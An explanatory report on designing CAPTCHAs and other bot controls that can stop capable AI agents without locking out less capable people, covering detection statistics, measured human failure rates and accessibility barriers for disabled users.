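# Designing controls that stop capable AI agents without locking out less capable humans

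## What is the overlap problem?

The overlap problem affects security controls that have to let people through and keep AI agents out. It arises when the most capable agents do better at a control's task than the least capable people it must admit. No level of difficulty then separates the two groups, because a test hard enough to stop every agent also stops some of those people.

An older version of the problem involves bears. In the 1980s bears kept wandering into the campgrounds of Yosemite National Park in California and breaking into the garbage bins, which was dangerous for the bears and for the campers. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2006), in *Human/Bear Security Trade-Off*, describes what the Park Service did about it. It installed armoured bins that took some working out: swing a latch, align two bits of handle. If the mechanism was too complicated, though, visitors couldn't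 open the bins either. One ranger supposedly blamed the "considerable overlap" in intelligence between the cleverest bears and "the dumbest tourists". (The remark may not be a ranger's at all. One of Schneier's readers found a web page from 1995 that credits it to a professor of engineering.)

Schneier adds that patience matters too, because people are clever but impatient, while bears are less clever but will spend hours on a bin. One reader estimated that a camper will spend about ten seconds on it and a bear will spend as long as it takes. The bin therefore has to be easy enough for someone who is barely trying and hard enough to resist an animal that can work on it all night. Rangers kept adding carabiners and inventing new latches as bears worked out the old ones, according to the public broadcaster KQED. Mazur, whom KQED interviewed, keeps a stack of the retired designs outside an office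 in Yosemite Valley and calls it the "bear locker graveyard".

Another of Schneier's readers pointed out on the day the post went up that an online test too hard for a program will also be too hard for some humans. The programs of 2006 were fairly crude. Online tests now also face AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that take actions, such as browsing, clicking or running commands, to reach a goal. An agent asked to find and book a cheap flight would open the airline's site, fill in the form and press the button. Older automated programs, usually called bots, mostly follow a script that a programmer wrote in advance, but an agent can work out what to do on a page that its makers never saw.

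### From distorted text to invisible scores

The best-known control of this kind is the CAPTCHA, an automated test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart", as von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues explain in *reCAPTCHA*. A CAPTCHA uses a program in place of the human judge who tries to tell a machine from a person in Alan Turing's original test.

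AltaVista, then a major search engine, introduced the first known CAPTCHA in 1997 to stop bots from flooding its form for submitting web addresses. The United Nations University reports that spam fell by 95%. Two years later, the news site Slashdot ran an online poll on the best graduate school in computer science, and students at Carnegie Mellon and MIT wrote programs to vote repeatedly for their schools. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while every other school received fewer than 1,000.

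*CAPTCHA*, a 2003 paper by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, mostly at Carnegie Mellon, formally defined an idea the group had introduced in 2000. A test is (α, β)-human executable if at least a share α of the human population passes it with probability greater than β. It is an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if, in addition, anyone with a program that passes with probability greater than η could use that program to solve an AI problem that no current program solves and that AI researchers agree is hard. In plainer terms, most people do better than β, and no program should do better than η without a research breakthrough. The test is useful as long as β is comfortably above η.

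In this definition, α is a share of the population, and nothing protects people who fall outside it. The value of η depends on the state of the art, as von Ahn and colleagues acknowledged. They pointed out that nobody can prove that a program cannot pass a test that a human can pass, since (on a mechanistic view) the human brain is itself a program that passes it. They also noted that many AI researchers expected all the hard problems to be solved eventually. They answered that a broken CAPTCHA would at least mean a solved AI problem, and that designers could then switch to a different problem. This works only while there are problems that nearly all people can solve quickly and programs can't.

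Reading distorted text was the first such problem, and it worked for a long time. As character-recognition software improved, designers distorted the text further, until people had trouble reading it too. In 2009 Google bought reCAPTCHA, a service that showed visitors scanned words from old books that software had failed to recognise, so each person who passed the test also helped to digitise a page. In December 2014, Google reported in *Are you a robot?* (Shet, 2014) that AI could read even the hardest distorted text with 99.8% accuracy, so such text was "no longer a dependable test" on its own.

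Google's replacement relied much less on the puzzle. A risk-analysis system looked at how a visitor behaved before, during and after the test. A visitor who seemed human only had to tick a box marked "I'm not a robot". If the analysis was inconclusive, the visitor got a challenge, which might now be to pick out all the cats or turkeys in a grid of photographs. Google introduced a version with no challenge in 2018. Liu (2018), in *Introducing reCAPTCHA v3*, explains that it gives the site a score based on how suspicious an interaction looks. The site's owner sets the threshold for letting visitors in, and can send anyone below it to a further check, such as phone verification.

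Both approaches are still in use. *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026), a paper that proposes a new kind of test, divides today's CAPTCHAs into puzzle-based and puzzle-less types. The puzzle-less type calculates a confidence score from details of the browser and device and from how the visitor uses the page. CAPTCHAs are also common. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) reports reCAPTCHA alone on about 3.6 million of the 29.9 million live business domains that the firm crawled in September 2026.

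When tests moved from puzzles to scores, they stopped measuring ability and started measuring how closely a visitor resembles the people who normally visit. A person can fall short on that too, for instance by using an unusual browser.

### How much traffic is automated

The most quoted estimate of how much web traffic comes from programs also relies on scores of this sort. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, an internet security company, found that bots made 57.5% of web page requests in June 2026. This figure can't show that bots now outnumber people online, despite headlines to that effect.

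Cloudflare's figure counts requests rather than visitors, and Sandi Besen of IBM Research notes in IBM's *The web's top user?* that a single question to a research agent can set off about 20 searches. The figure also covers only web pages, leaving out video streaming, mobile apps, gaming and email. When TechnologyChecker used Cloudflare's data to count web requests of every kind, bots made 35.49% of them in July to September 2026, so people still made well over half. Cloudflare's data also covers only its own network, which the company says in *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear) has more than 20% of the web behind it. That is a large share, but still a minority.

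Most of these bots also aren't agents in the sense used here. Many are crawlers, which copy pages for search engines or for training AI models and never try to open an account or buy anything. Osmonbekov cites an estimate from the security firm HUMAN that training crawlers make up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic. The same firm found that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms had grown by 7,851% in a year, but we can't tell from a growth rate alone how many of these agents there are.

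A more basic problem is that the 57.5% is an estimate that depends on how requests are classified. Cloudflare's technical documentation page *Bot classes* labels traffic that scores 1 to 29 "likely automated" and traffic that scores 30 to 99 "likely human", so an agent that looks enough like a person is counted as human. Small changes in classification can also move the total. On 24 September 2026 the bot share rose by about two points worldwide, with a jump on the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore. TechnologyChecker's analyst suspects that Cloudflare changed what it labels as automated, since people and bots in unrelated countries are unlikely to have changed their habits overnight. The agents that the estimate is most likely to miss are the humanlike ones, which matter most for the overlap problem.

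### Person, permission and intention

So far the question has been whether a visitor is a person. Site owners often want to know instead whether the visitor is authorised, meaning that someone with the right to give permission has done so, or whether a person intended a particular action. These questions are easy to confuse because, for most of the web's history, a person who was logged in and clicking was probably allowed to be there and probably meant to click. When the visitor is an agent, the answer to one question is no longer a good guide to the other two.

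A free email service wants to know that a person is opening each account, because otherwise, as von Ahn and colleagues described, bots will register thousands of accounts every minute. It hardly needs to check permission, since anyone may join. However, a spammer whom the service banned last week could come back and fill in the form by hand. The spammer would pass the CAPTCHA, being a person, but wouldn't be authorised to open an account.

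Suppose someone gives an AI assistant a card and asks it to buy a ticket for a particular train. The visitor to the railway's site is a program, but the cardholder has authorised the purchase. If the railway is happy to sell through assistants, a CAPTCHA at the checkout turns away a paying customer. If the railway forbids automated purchases, the customer has given permission and the railway has not, and a test for being human can't settle whose permission counts. A human thief using a stolen card number could also pass that test.

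Someone asks an agent to tidy a folder, and the agent starts to delete an old draft that turns out to be the only copy. The files belong to a real person and the agent has permission to work in the folder, but nobody intended to delete that draft. People also delete files by mistake, so many programs show a confirmation prompt, which asks whoever is operating the interface to confirm an action before it happens. An agent operating the interface can answer the prompt itself, so the click no longer shows that a person has thought about the action.

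According to Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic*, Thales, which sells protection against bots, now treats AI agents as a third kind of automated traffic, alongside good bots and bad ones. Legitimate and malicious automation are hard to tell apart because both use the same channels. Knowing that a visitor is a program is now a much weaker reason to block it than it used to be, because the program may be acting for a customer.

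### Errors and friction

A control can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance lets through an agent that the control was meant to stop, and a false rejection refuses a person whom it was meant to admit. Both definitions depend on the control's purpose, so its owner has to decide that purpose before anyone can count the errors. For example, letting an assistant buy a train ticket with the approval of both the customer and the railway is not a false acceptance, because nobody meant to stop it.

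Controls also create friction, even when nothing goes wrong. Friction is the time, effort or attention that a control requires from the people it admits. Google promoted its 2018 score to site owners largely as a way to protect a site without interrupting anyone.

In practice, enough friction has the same effect as false rejection. One of Schneier's readers, who knew the national parks' bins well, complained that people can use them but won't. A camper who leaves a bag of rubbish next to the bin hasn't failed any test, but the bin still hasn't worked. Likewise, a customer who sees a third grid of photographs and closes the page may never be recorded as refused, so a count of wrong answers will miss such people.

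### Who the "less capable" people are

In this report, "less capable" means less able to do the control's particular task at that moment. It has little to do with intelligence, so the ranger's joke about the dumbest tourists is a poor guide to who gets locked out. Von Ahn and colleagues noted in their definition that success might depend on a person's native language or sensory disabilities, and gave the example of colour-blind people facing a test that requires telling colours apart. A blind lawyer is less capable at picking out photographs of buses. So is an older person whose eyesight or grip on a small screen has declined, and so is someone reading the instructions in a second language who has never met the word "crosswalk".

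Many others are less capable only temporarily. A parent holding a toddler may fail a puzzle on their phone that they could solve in three seconds at a desk. Someone with two minutes left to book the last seat on a train will make mistakes, and someone half-listening to a meeting will click "OK" on nearly anything. The group a control must admit therefore keeps changing, and a designer who tests the control on alert colleagues in a quiet office will miss most of that group.

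Agents are also uneven, and can be very strong at one task but oddly weak at the next. In *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, Schneier (2026) relays an account of a Claude model that went over a simple odd-shape-out puzzle again and again until time ran out, even though the model is so powerful that its maker, Anthropic, restricts access to it.

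## Why does making a test harder stop working?

Suppose a site gives every visitor a puzzle, scores the answer, and admits any visitor who reaches a pass mark. People's scores vary because some people are better at the puzzle than others and everyone has bad days. Programs' scores vary too. If the site raises the pass mark, it stops more programs (fewer false acceptances) but also turns away more people (more false rejections). How many people it turns away for each program it stops depends on how the two sets of scores are distributed.

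The table below illustrates this with invented numbers. It assumes that scores for people, an older program and a current AI agent follow bell curves of the same width. Most of the older program's scores are far below people's, and the agent's are slightly above.

| Pass mark | People who pass | Older programs that pass | AI agents that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 95% | 32% | 98% |
| Low | 80% | 10% | 90% |
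| Middling | 50% | 2% | 67% |
| High | 20% | 0.2% | 34% |
| Very high | 4% | under 0.01% | 10% |

Raising the mark is worthwhile at first against the older program. Going from "very low" to "low" cuts the program's pass rate from 32% to 10%, but it also refuses 15 people in every 100. The same step stops only 8 agents in every 100. To stop 90 agents in every 100, the site has to refuse 96 people in every 100.

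The overlap problem arises whenever an agent does better than the people in the lower part of the range, even if it doesn't beat the average person.

*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes the same trade-off in AI-text detectors. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and it doesn't change how much AI and human writing overlap. A better detector can use more of the evidence, but "no cleverer classifier can recover information that the observation does not contain".

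A designer can also switch to a different task, as von Ahn and colleagues proposed, and hope that agents are bad at it. But the new task also changes how well people do. *Perceptual Gaps* (2026), a paper on CAPTCHAs that use overlapping audio and pictures made of typed characters, warns that some tasks that may be hard for AI are unsuitable for young, elderly or disabled people.

### Retries and repeated tests

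If the site keeps the same puzzle and changes the number of tries, it still admits a larger share of agents than of people. This example uses the "low" mark in the table, which 80% of people and 90% of agents reach, and assumes that tries are independent. With three tries, a person's chance of failing all of them is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, so the site admits 99.2% of people and, by the same calculation, 99.9% of agents. If the site instead requires two passes in a row, it admits 64% of people and 81% of agents.

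Repetition worked much better against older programs. Von Ahn and colleagues showed in 2003 that if people are even slightly better at a test than programs are, a site can widen the gap as much as it likes by repeating the test enough times. In their example, a program that passes 10% of the time has a 1% chance of passing twice in a row.

But people's chances of passing fall as well. In *Chernoff-type Direct Product Theorems*, Impagliazzo, Jaiswal and Kabanets (2008) studied a more lenient rule, where the site sets several puzzles and admits anyone who solves more than a certain share of them. They proved that this widens the gap between legitimate users and attackers, even when the visitor gets all the puzzles at once, provided that legitimate users are more likely than attackers to solve each one.

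Suppose the site asks for three correct answers out of five. In the invented example, 94.2% of people get in but only 0.9% of the older programs do, so the test separates these two groups far better than a single puzzle would. However, 99.1% of the agents also get in, because repetition increases the advantage of whichever group solves the puzzles more often, which here is the agents.

Assuming that each try is independent overstates how much retries help people. The 80% pass rate could mean that four-fifths of people always pass and one-fifth never do, in which case allowing three tries would leave it at 80%. Real populations fall between these two cases, but retries won't help a blind visitor if every puzzle relies on photographs.

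### How much one result can reveal

If agents pass more often than people, a pass is weak evidence that the visitor is an agent. The site can't do much with this evidence, because refusing everyone who passes would block 90% of agents but also 80% of people. Two standard measures quantify how weak the evidence is.

The first is AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen agent as more agent-like than a randomly chosen person, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of agents the detector catches against the share of people it wrongly flags, as its threshold changes.

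Unlike AUC, which describes a detector, total variation distance (TV) describes the evidence. TV is half the sum of the absolute differences between each possible result's probability for people and its probability for agents. It ranges from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap. In the example, people's and agents' pass rates differ by 0.10, and so do their failure rates, so TV is 0.10.

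Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit that connects the two:

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The paper is about text, but its result holds for any two distributions. A detector that wrongly flags a given share of people can catch at most that share of agents plus TV, up to a maximum of 1. The formula is the area under this limit when it is plotted for every share of people from 0 to 1.

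With a TV of 0.10, the limit is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005, so no detector that uses this single result can exceed an AUC of 0.595. Because the result is only a pass or fail, the best possible detector has an AUC of 0.55, which it reaches by ranking visitors who pass as more agent-like than visitors who fail. If the site had equal numbers of people and agents, the detector would misjudge 45% of them, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

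Site owners usually want far more than this. Sadasivan and colleagues give the example of a detector that catches over 90% of AI text and wrongly flags under 1% of human text, which requires a TV of at least 0.89. With a TV of 0.10, a site that refused only 1% of people could catch at most 11% of agents. If the site knew only whether each visitor passed or failed, it would catch little more than 1%.

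Sadasivan and colleagues also argued that text detection would get harder as language models wrote more like people. They estimated TV for four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and found that the larger versions produced text closer to human writing. This forecast has held up less well than the theorem. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that the leading models now match purpose-built detectors and almost never mistake human writing for AI, although they flag more of the newest human-labelled text. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that Pangram, a commercial detector, wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts. The number of AI-rewritten abstracts it missed depended strongly on which model version had rewritten them.

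This is consistent with the limit. A page of text contains hundreds of word choices, so TV for the whole page can be close to 1 even if each choice reveals very little, whereas a puzzle gives only a single pass or fail.

### When more evidence helps

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied to Sadasivan and colleagues that small differences add up over many samples. One post from a social media account may reveal almost nothing about whether a person or a program runs it, but the account's posts together can reveal much more. If the two distributions differ at all and the posts are independent, TV for the whole collection rises towards 1 as posts are added, and so does the limit on AUC. In one of their experiments, giving a simple detector two passages instead of one raised its AUC from 0.73 to 0.97.

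The number of observations a detector needs grows in proportion to 1/TV², so halving TV requires about four times as many. Von Ahn and colleagues had found the same relation for repeated CAPTCHAs, with people's lead over programs in place of TV. In the example of 80% and 90%, about 100 results from each visitor would raise the AUC to roughly 0.98.

No one will solve 100 puzzles to buy a train ticket, but a site can record many small actions while a visitor solves one. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) found that people and agents did about equally well on two kinds of picture CAPTCHA but clicked in measurably different patterns.

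Collecting more observations doesn't help if the two distributions are identical, because the total variation distance between them stays at zero. It also helps less when the observations depend on one another. In the extreme case, a hundred copies of the same result give a detector no more information than one. Chakraborty and colleagues worked out how many more observations a detector needs when they are dependent.

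Detection also depends on whose distribution the detector knows. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, points out that both of the 2023 results treat human writing as a single known distribution. In a university, each student writes differently, and the person marking an essay usually doesn't know how that student writes. The puzzle example has the same weakness because its 80% is an average. Some people will pass 90% of the time, as the agent does, and even after 100 puzzles the site couldn't tell them from the agent by pass rate.

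### When agents are rare

Even a detector with low error rates can block many people if most visitors are people. In another invented example, a site gets 100,000 visits, 2% of them from agents, and its detector blocks 95% of agent visits and 1% of human visits. It blocks 1,900 of the 2,000 agent visits and 980 of the 98,000 human visits, so about a third of the visits it blocks are from people.

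The 2% in this example is the base rate, the share of visits made by agents. If agents made only 0.1% of the visits, the same detector would block 95 agents and 999 people. If they made half the visits, it would block 47,500 agents and 500 people. The detector is equally accurate in each case, but a refusal is strong evidence of an agent only when agents are common. Estimates of automated traffic depend heavily on how the estimator classifies visitors, so a site's owner may not know which case applies.

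Security engineers ran into this problem long before AI agents. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) considered software that watches for break-ins on an imagined small computer network, where about 20 of the million log entries produced each day came from intruders. For two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine, the software could raise a false alarm on only one harmless entry in 100,000, even if it caught every intruder. At one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be genuine, and Axelsson expected that nobody would bother to respond to them. A security officer at least sees the false alarms, but when a website wrongly refuses people, they may be the only ones who notice.

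### What an average error rate hides

The detector in the illustration refuses 1% of people, but that average can hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose all 980 people refused belong to a group that makes up 5% of the people, perhaps those who use a particular kind of assistive software. The group accounts for 4,900 visits, so the detector refuses one in five of its members and nobody else. If the group has only half of the errors, its members face a 10% chance of refusal and everyone else faces about 0.5%.

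Garland shows that some of this harm is unavoidable when a detector has only one piece of work to judge. The share of any group that the detector wrongly flags is at least the share of AI output it catches minus the total variation distance (TV) between that group's work and the AI's. If the TV is 0.5, a detector that catches 95% of AI output must wrongly flag at least 45% of the group. A promise to protect every individual limits detection even more. In one of Garland's illustrations, the student whose writing is closest to an AI's has a TV of 0.05 from it. A university that wants no student to face more than a 1% risk of false accusation can then catch at most 6% of AI-written work.

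These limits depend on TVs that nobody has measured directly, so we can't use them to estimate how large the harm is in practice. In the best-known measurement, a 2023 experiment that Schnell recounts, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven text detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays. Several of these early detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language may stick to familiar words and constructions.

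Better-matched data can avoid that result. Schnell also describes work by Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors for essays from a graduate admissions test. The detectors were near-perfect in accuracy and showed no sign of disadvantaging non-native speakers. So a group's overlap with AI depends partly on what the detector measures, and the detectors of 2023 are a poor guide to today's. A site owner still can't assume that a detector that works for one population will work for another.

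Something similar happens on the web to people who share an internet address. Many internet providers, especially in Africa and parts of Asia, have fewer addresses than customers, so they put hundreds or thousands of customers behind one address. Customers don't choose this and mostly don't know about it. Giotsas and Fayed found in *One IP address, many users* that sites using Cloudflare were three times more likely to restrict the number of requests from these shared addresses than from others. Yet Cloudflare's scores suggested that less of the traffic from shared addresses was automated, an average of 7% compared with 13.1% elsewhere. Cloudflare's bot detection did not show the bias. Giotsas and Fayed think the likely cause is the sites' own rules, which can catch legitimate visitors when many share an address.

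Garland recommends that institutions test for such harm before using a detector, by running it on work they know people produced and reporting the error rate separately for each group and each type of task. This is easier for a university, which can collect essays from students whose first language it knows, than for a website operator, who often doesn't know who the visitors are and never hears from most of those the site turns away.

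## How often do people fail these tests, and who is locked out?

Website operators hear little from the people they refuse, so the best evidence comes from researchers who watch people take the tests. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) had 1,400 people solve ten CAPTCHAs each, mostly of types the researchers had found on 200 popular websites. They recruited everyone through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people to do small online tasks.

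| Test | Average time (seconds) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA tick-box | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% needed no puzzle |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% agreement |
| reCAPTCHA pictures | 15–26 | 81% correct |
| hCaptcha pictures | 18–32 | 71–81% correct |
| Arkose games (such as turning an object) | 18–42 | not available |
| Geetest slider | 28–30 | not available |

People paid to do online tasks got about one picture puzzle in five wrong. hCaptcha's harder setting lowered their accuracy from 81% to 71%, but the harder setting of its rival, reCAPTCHA, made almost no difference.

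The tick-box pass rates depend on Google's risk analysis rather than on people's skill. With a tick, 85% of people got through on the easy setting and 71% on the strict setting.

As a stand-in for accuracy on distorted text, the researchers showed each image to three people and counted how often at least two typed the same thing. This is a rough measure, since two people can agree on a wrong answer. On the hardest type, where lines or shapes covered part of the letters, agreement was 50% when capitalization had to match and 73% when it didn't.

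The times may be too low. Half of the people in the main study knew it was about CAPTCHAs, while the other half thought they were testing forms for creating accounts. The second group took 27% longer on average, although they also had more work to do. For each test, the researchers also discarded the slowest 50 of 1,000 times, assuming these people had stopped to do something else. Some probably had, but the cut would also remove anyone who was really struggling.

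Searles and colleagues also compared people with bots, and the bots were more accurate on every type of test with figures for both. But the bot figures came from papers published between 2013 and 2021, and those bots were never tested on the puzzles that these participants saw. The comparison suggests that bots had overtaken people by 2023, but it doesn't show by how much.

### Wrong answers and failed visits

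People did much better on a real website. For *Dazed & Confused* (2023), Searles, Prapty and Tsudik added reCAPTCHA v2, a tick-box with a picture puzzle as backup, to a live service at the University of California, Irvine. Over 13 months, 3,625 identified people, nearly all students, used the service to create accounts or recover passwords without knowing they were in a study. The tick-box alone was enough in 80% of sessions and took 1.9 seconds on average. When pictures appeared, people got 93% of them right, and the whole process took about 10 seconds.

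People gave 143 wrong answers to the picture puzzles, but only 19 of 9,538 sessions (0.2%) ended in failure, because people could usually try again after a wrong answer.

These results are close to a best case. Most students at the university are between 18 and 24, and Searles, Prapty and Tsudik say their data gives an "optimistic" view of CAPTCHAs because young, tech-savvy people are the most used to them. The service belonged to the school of computer science, and the researchers chose reCAPTCHA's "easy" setting. Students also could not give up, because they needed the account for their courses.

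Retries helped these students but don't help someone who can't see the pictures. Neither large study reports results for disabled people separately, so the overall failure rate could be low even if one group fails nearly every time.

### People who give up

To measure how many people leave, Searles and colleagues ran a follow-up study. Of the 574 people who started it, 174 (30%) left before the end. In the groups that thought they were testing account forms, 120 of 320 people left (38%), and nearly half of these went before solving a single CAPTCHA. In the groups that knew what they had signed up for, 54 of 254 left (21%). (The paper's own figure, that people in the forms groups were 120% more likely to leave, compares the numbers who left without allowing for how many started.)

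The slider, where people drag a puzzle piece into a gap, accounted for 46 of the 174 departures, more than any other test.

A shop shouldn't expect to lose 30% of its customers, though, because these people faced ten tests in a row for between 30 cents and $1.50, and the researchers don't know why they left. Someone buying the last concert ticket has much more reason to persist than someone who was only half-planning to leave a comment. When the pay was doubled, departures fell from 81 to 39 in the forms groups but rose from 22 to 32 in the others.

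### Age and experience

Older participants were slower on nearly every test. Times rose by an average of 0.09 seconds per year of age, so a 70-year-old would take about 3.6 seconds longer than a 30-year-old. This small difference may not hold for older people in general, because only 58 of the 1,400 participants were 60 or over, and all of them were comfortable enough online to earn money there. The age analysis covers only speed, so it can't show whether older people make more mistakes.

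Newer puzzles may be harder for less capable people. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents 27 types of puzzle designed to stop AI agents, including moving jigsaws and shapes that are visible only while they move. It reports that people solved 98.8%, but those people had a background in computing. Eight people without that background solved 85.2%. The lowest-scoring participant, aged between 80 and 90, solved 18 of the 27.

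Only one of the eight participants was over 60, so that person's result is nearly all of the study's evidence about older people. One person can't represent an age group, and a younger participant with a master's degree in finance managed only 22. The designers had already dropped any type of puzzle that people failed more than about 10% of the time in a pilot. Even so, the computing group took 31 seconds per puzzle on average, and two minutes on one type that involved matching views of a wireframe shape.

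Smaller studies also find that people struggle with tests already in use. In *IllusionCAPTCHA* (2025), 23 people had a minute for each try at some existing CAPTCHAs, and most failed on the first try. Some needed more than three tries at the picture and reasoning tests. The researchers copied the puzzles into a questionnaire instead of using the live versions, which may partly explain why these people did much worse than the students at Irvine. People often made the same mistakes as AI models, which makes a wrong answer less useful for telling the two apart.

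### Who each test excludes

The most detailed account of who can't pass is *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021), from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops the web's technical standards. It is still a draft. Sajka (2025), one of its editors, wrote that nobody had edited it recently and that its section on newer methods needs updating. The barriers it describes are mostly the same today, because they depend on what people can see, hear and do.

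Most CAPTCHAs require sight. Blind people often use screen readers, software that reads a page aloud or sends it to a braille display but can't read distorted letters in an image. These letters are also hard for people with low vision or dyslexia, and picture puzzles are hard for people who have trouble processing what they see. In late 2023 and early 2024, WebAIM asked 1,539 screen reader users which web features caused them most trouble. CAPTCHAs came first by a clear margin, ahead of unlabelled images and confusing menus (*Screen Reader User Survey #10 Results*), and the ranking has barely changed in 14 years.

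The survey measures frustration rather than failure, and its volunteers may not be typical of screen reader users. But it helps explain why site owners hear so little about the problem, since two-thirds of respondents said they rarely or never contact owners about a barrier.

Audio CAPTCHAs exclude deaf people and many who are hard of hearing. They also exclude people with an auditory processing disorder, who can hear sounds but struggle to understand them, and anyone in a noisy room or without working speakers.

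W3C points out that many tests also require people to read and type English. Someone who reads Arabic or Thai may not recognise a distorted Latin letter or have it on their keyboard. An earlier study by Bursztein and colleagues found that people outside the United States generally took longer on English-language tests. Translation alone doesn't solve the problem, because the test's design also matters. In *A Usable and Secure Bengali CAPTCHA* (2026), people solved between 56% and 90% of the challenges, depending on which of six versions they saw.

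Other tests rely on memory and reasoning. *When Being Wrong Is Right* (Bao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes an audio test in which the listener must keep a running total through a series of additions and subtractions. Even simple sums are hard for people with dyscalculia, a learning disability that affects arithmetic. W3C cites a study by Gafni and Nagar as evidence that people with learning disabilities solve distorted-text tests less reliably. Tests that expect several attempts can also shut out people with anxiety disorders, who may find each failure harder to disregard.

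Slider and jigsaw tests require fine movement. A person with a tremor may know where the piece goes but be unable to put it there. Many people who can't use a mouse depend on a keyboard.

Some tests require speed. In one of Liu and colleagues' puzzles, people have to click on red dots as they appear. More often, the website sets the time limit and ends the session while the visitor is still replaying an audio clip. Slow connections make this worse. Some of the moving puzzles load more than 9 megabytes of images each, which is a lot for someone with a weak signal or an expensive data plan.

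Invisible tests require none of these abilities, but they can mistake people who use assistive technology for bots. If the site then requires a phone check, people without a suitable phone are locked out.

### Why a description or a recording doesn't solve it

Web designers normally make a picture accessible by attaching a short description, known as alternative text, for screen readers to read out. With a CAPTCHA, this would give away the answer. If the site labelled one photograph "bus" and the next "bicycle", a blind visitor could pick out the buses, but so could a simple program that reads the labels. Designers can therefore label the image as a CAPTCHA but cannot describe what it shows.

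The usual alternative is a recording of letters, numbers or words. Programs can recognise speech too, so designers add noise and distortion, which make the recording hard for people to understand. In 2003 the news site CNET reported that four people with good hearing tried the audio test for Hotmail, Microsoft's email service, and none could understand it.

A recording is also harder to work with than a picture, because a listener can't linger on a sound the way a sighted person can on a distorted word. Many audio tests have no way to pause or rewind, and some play a new clip if the listener misses part of the first. The screen reader may also talk over the recording while a blind person is trying to find the answer box. W3C reports that people do better when they can control the audio without leaving that box.

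People did poorly on these tests in older studies summarized by Searles and colleagues. In 2010, Bursztein and colleagues found that people agreed on the answer to only 31% of audio tests, compared with 71% of distorted-text tests, and that audio tests took about three times as long. A 2009 study of 162 participants by Bigham and Cavender found success rates of 39–43% for audio and 80% for text. Its blind participants took about 51 seconds on average.

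Recent designs are better. Bao and colleagues built two audio tests around sounds that people reliably mishear, and the correct answer is the one most listeners give. In their user study, people passed one test 78% of the time, the other 90%, and both 76%. If failures on the two tests were unrelated, people would have passed both about 70% of the time, so some of the same people were probably failing both. This design could also exclude people in a new way, because someone with unusual hearing may hear the sound correctly and therefore fail.

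Even a good recording doesn't help someone who is both deaf and blind. In WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results*, from July and August 2026, 6.5% of the 1,780 respondents said they were blind and also deaf or hard of hearing. W3C found that reCAPTCHA v2 sometimes withheld the audio version and told visitors that their computer or network might be sending automated queries, which left blind visitors with no test they could take.

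W3C recommends that sites offer several kinds of challenge so that visitors can choose one that suits them, but an attacker can then choose the kind that is easiest for programs. Searles, Prapty and Tsudik raise this concern about reCAPTCHA's audio option. Removing that option would stop attackers from using it, but it would also shut out the people who depend on it.

### What the accessibility rules allow

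W3C's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) normally require images to have a text alternative that serves the same purpose. They make an exception for CAPTCHAs if the site provides text that identifies the image as a CAPTCHA and explains its purpose, and also offers a version that uses a different sense. A picture puzzle with an audio version can meet both conditions and still exclude people who are both deaf and blind. The exception covers only the test's content, so the rest of the page, including the submit button, must follow the normal rules.

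The newer WCAG 2.2 adds a login rule called "Accessible Authentication (Minimum)". *CAPTCHA, when security takes precedence over accessibility* (accessibilite.public.lu, 2025), from Luxembourg's public accessibility website, explains that a site shouldn't make people pass a cognitive test, such as a puzzle or a calculation, unless it offers an alternative or some help. Object recognition is exempt, so a site can still ask people to find the buses if it also offers a version that doesn't rely on sight. The security question "what is half of 10?", which appeared on a Luxembourg government portal in September 2025, isn't exempt because it is a calculation.

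The exemption leaves one of the most familiar types of CAPTCHA in place. For many people, naming objects in small, blurry photographs is no easier than halving ten, and it's hard to see why it should count as easier. According to accessibilite.public.lu, the new rule was expected to reach public websites and apps through a 2026 update to EN 301 549, the European accessibility standard.

accessibilite.public.lu also checked how common CAPTCHAs are on Luxembourg's public websites. In September 2025 it scanned 821 sites with a tool that recognises 13 CAPTCHA products and found one on 101 of them, or about one in eight. Google's reCAPTCHA was on 98 of these, and 53 of those used the version with picture puzzles. Most of the 101 sites belonged to local authorities and public institutions, and only six to central government.

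The scan probably missed some sites, since staff found inaccessible CAPTCHAs by hand that the tool hadn't detected. It shows only where the tests are, and nobody counted how many residents had failed one. But a resident who needs a form from their local council can't get it anywhere else, whereas someone who can't get past the test on a shop's website can usually try another shop.

Some blind people now use language models to solve CAPTCHAs, with a high success rate, according to accessibilite.public.lu. In WebAIM's 2026 survey, 41% of screen reader users said they commonly use AI for guidance with online tasks, although the survey had no question specifically about CAPTCHAs. A CAPTCHA that became better at stopping AI would again lock out people who rely on AI to solve it.

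## Can AI agents now pass the tests?

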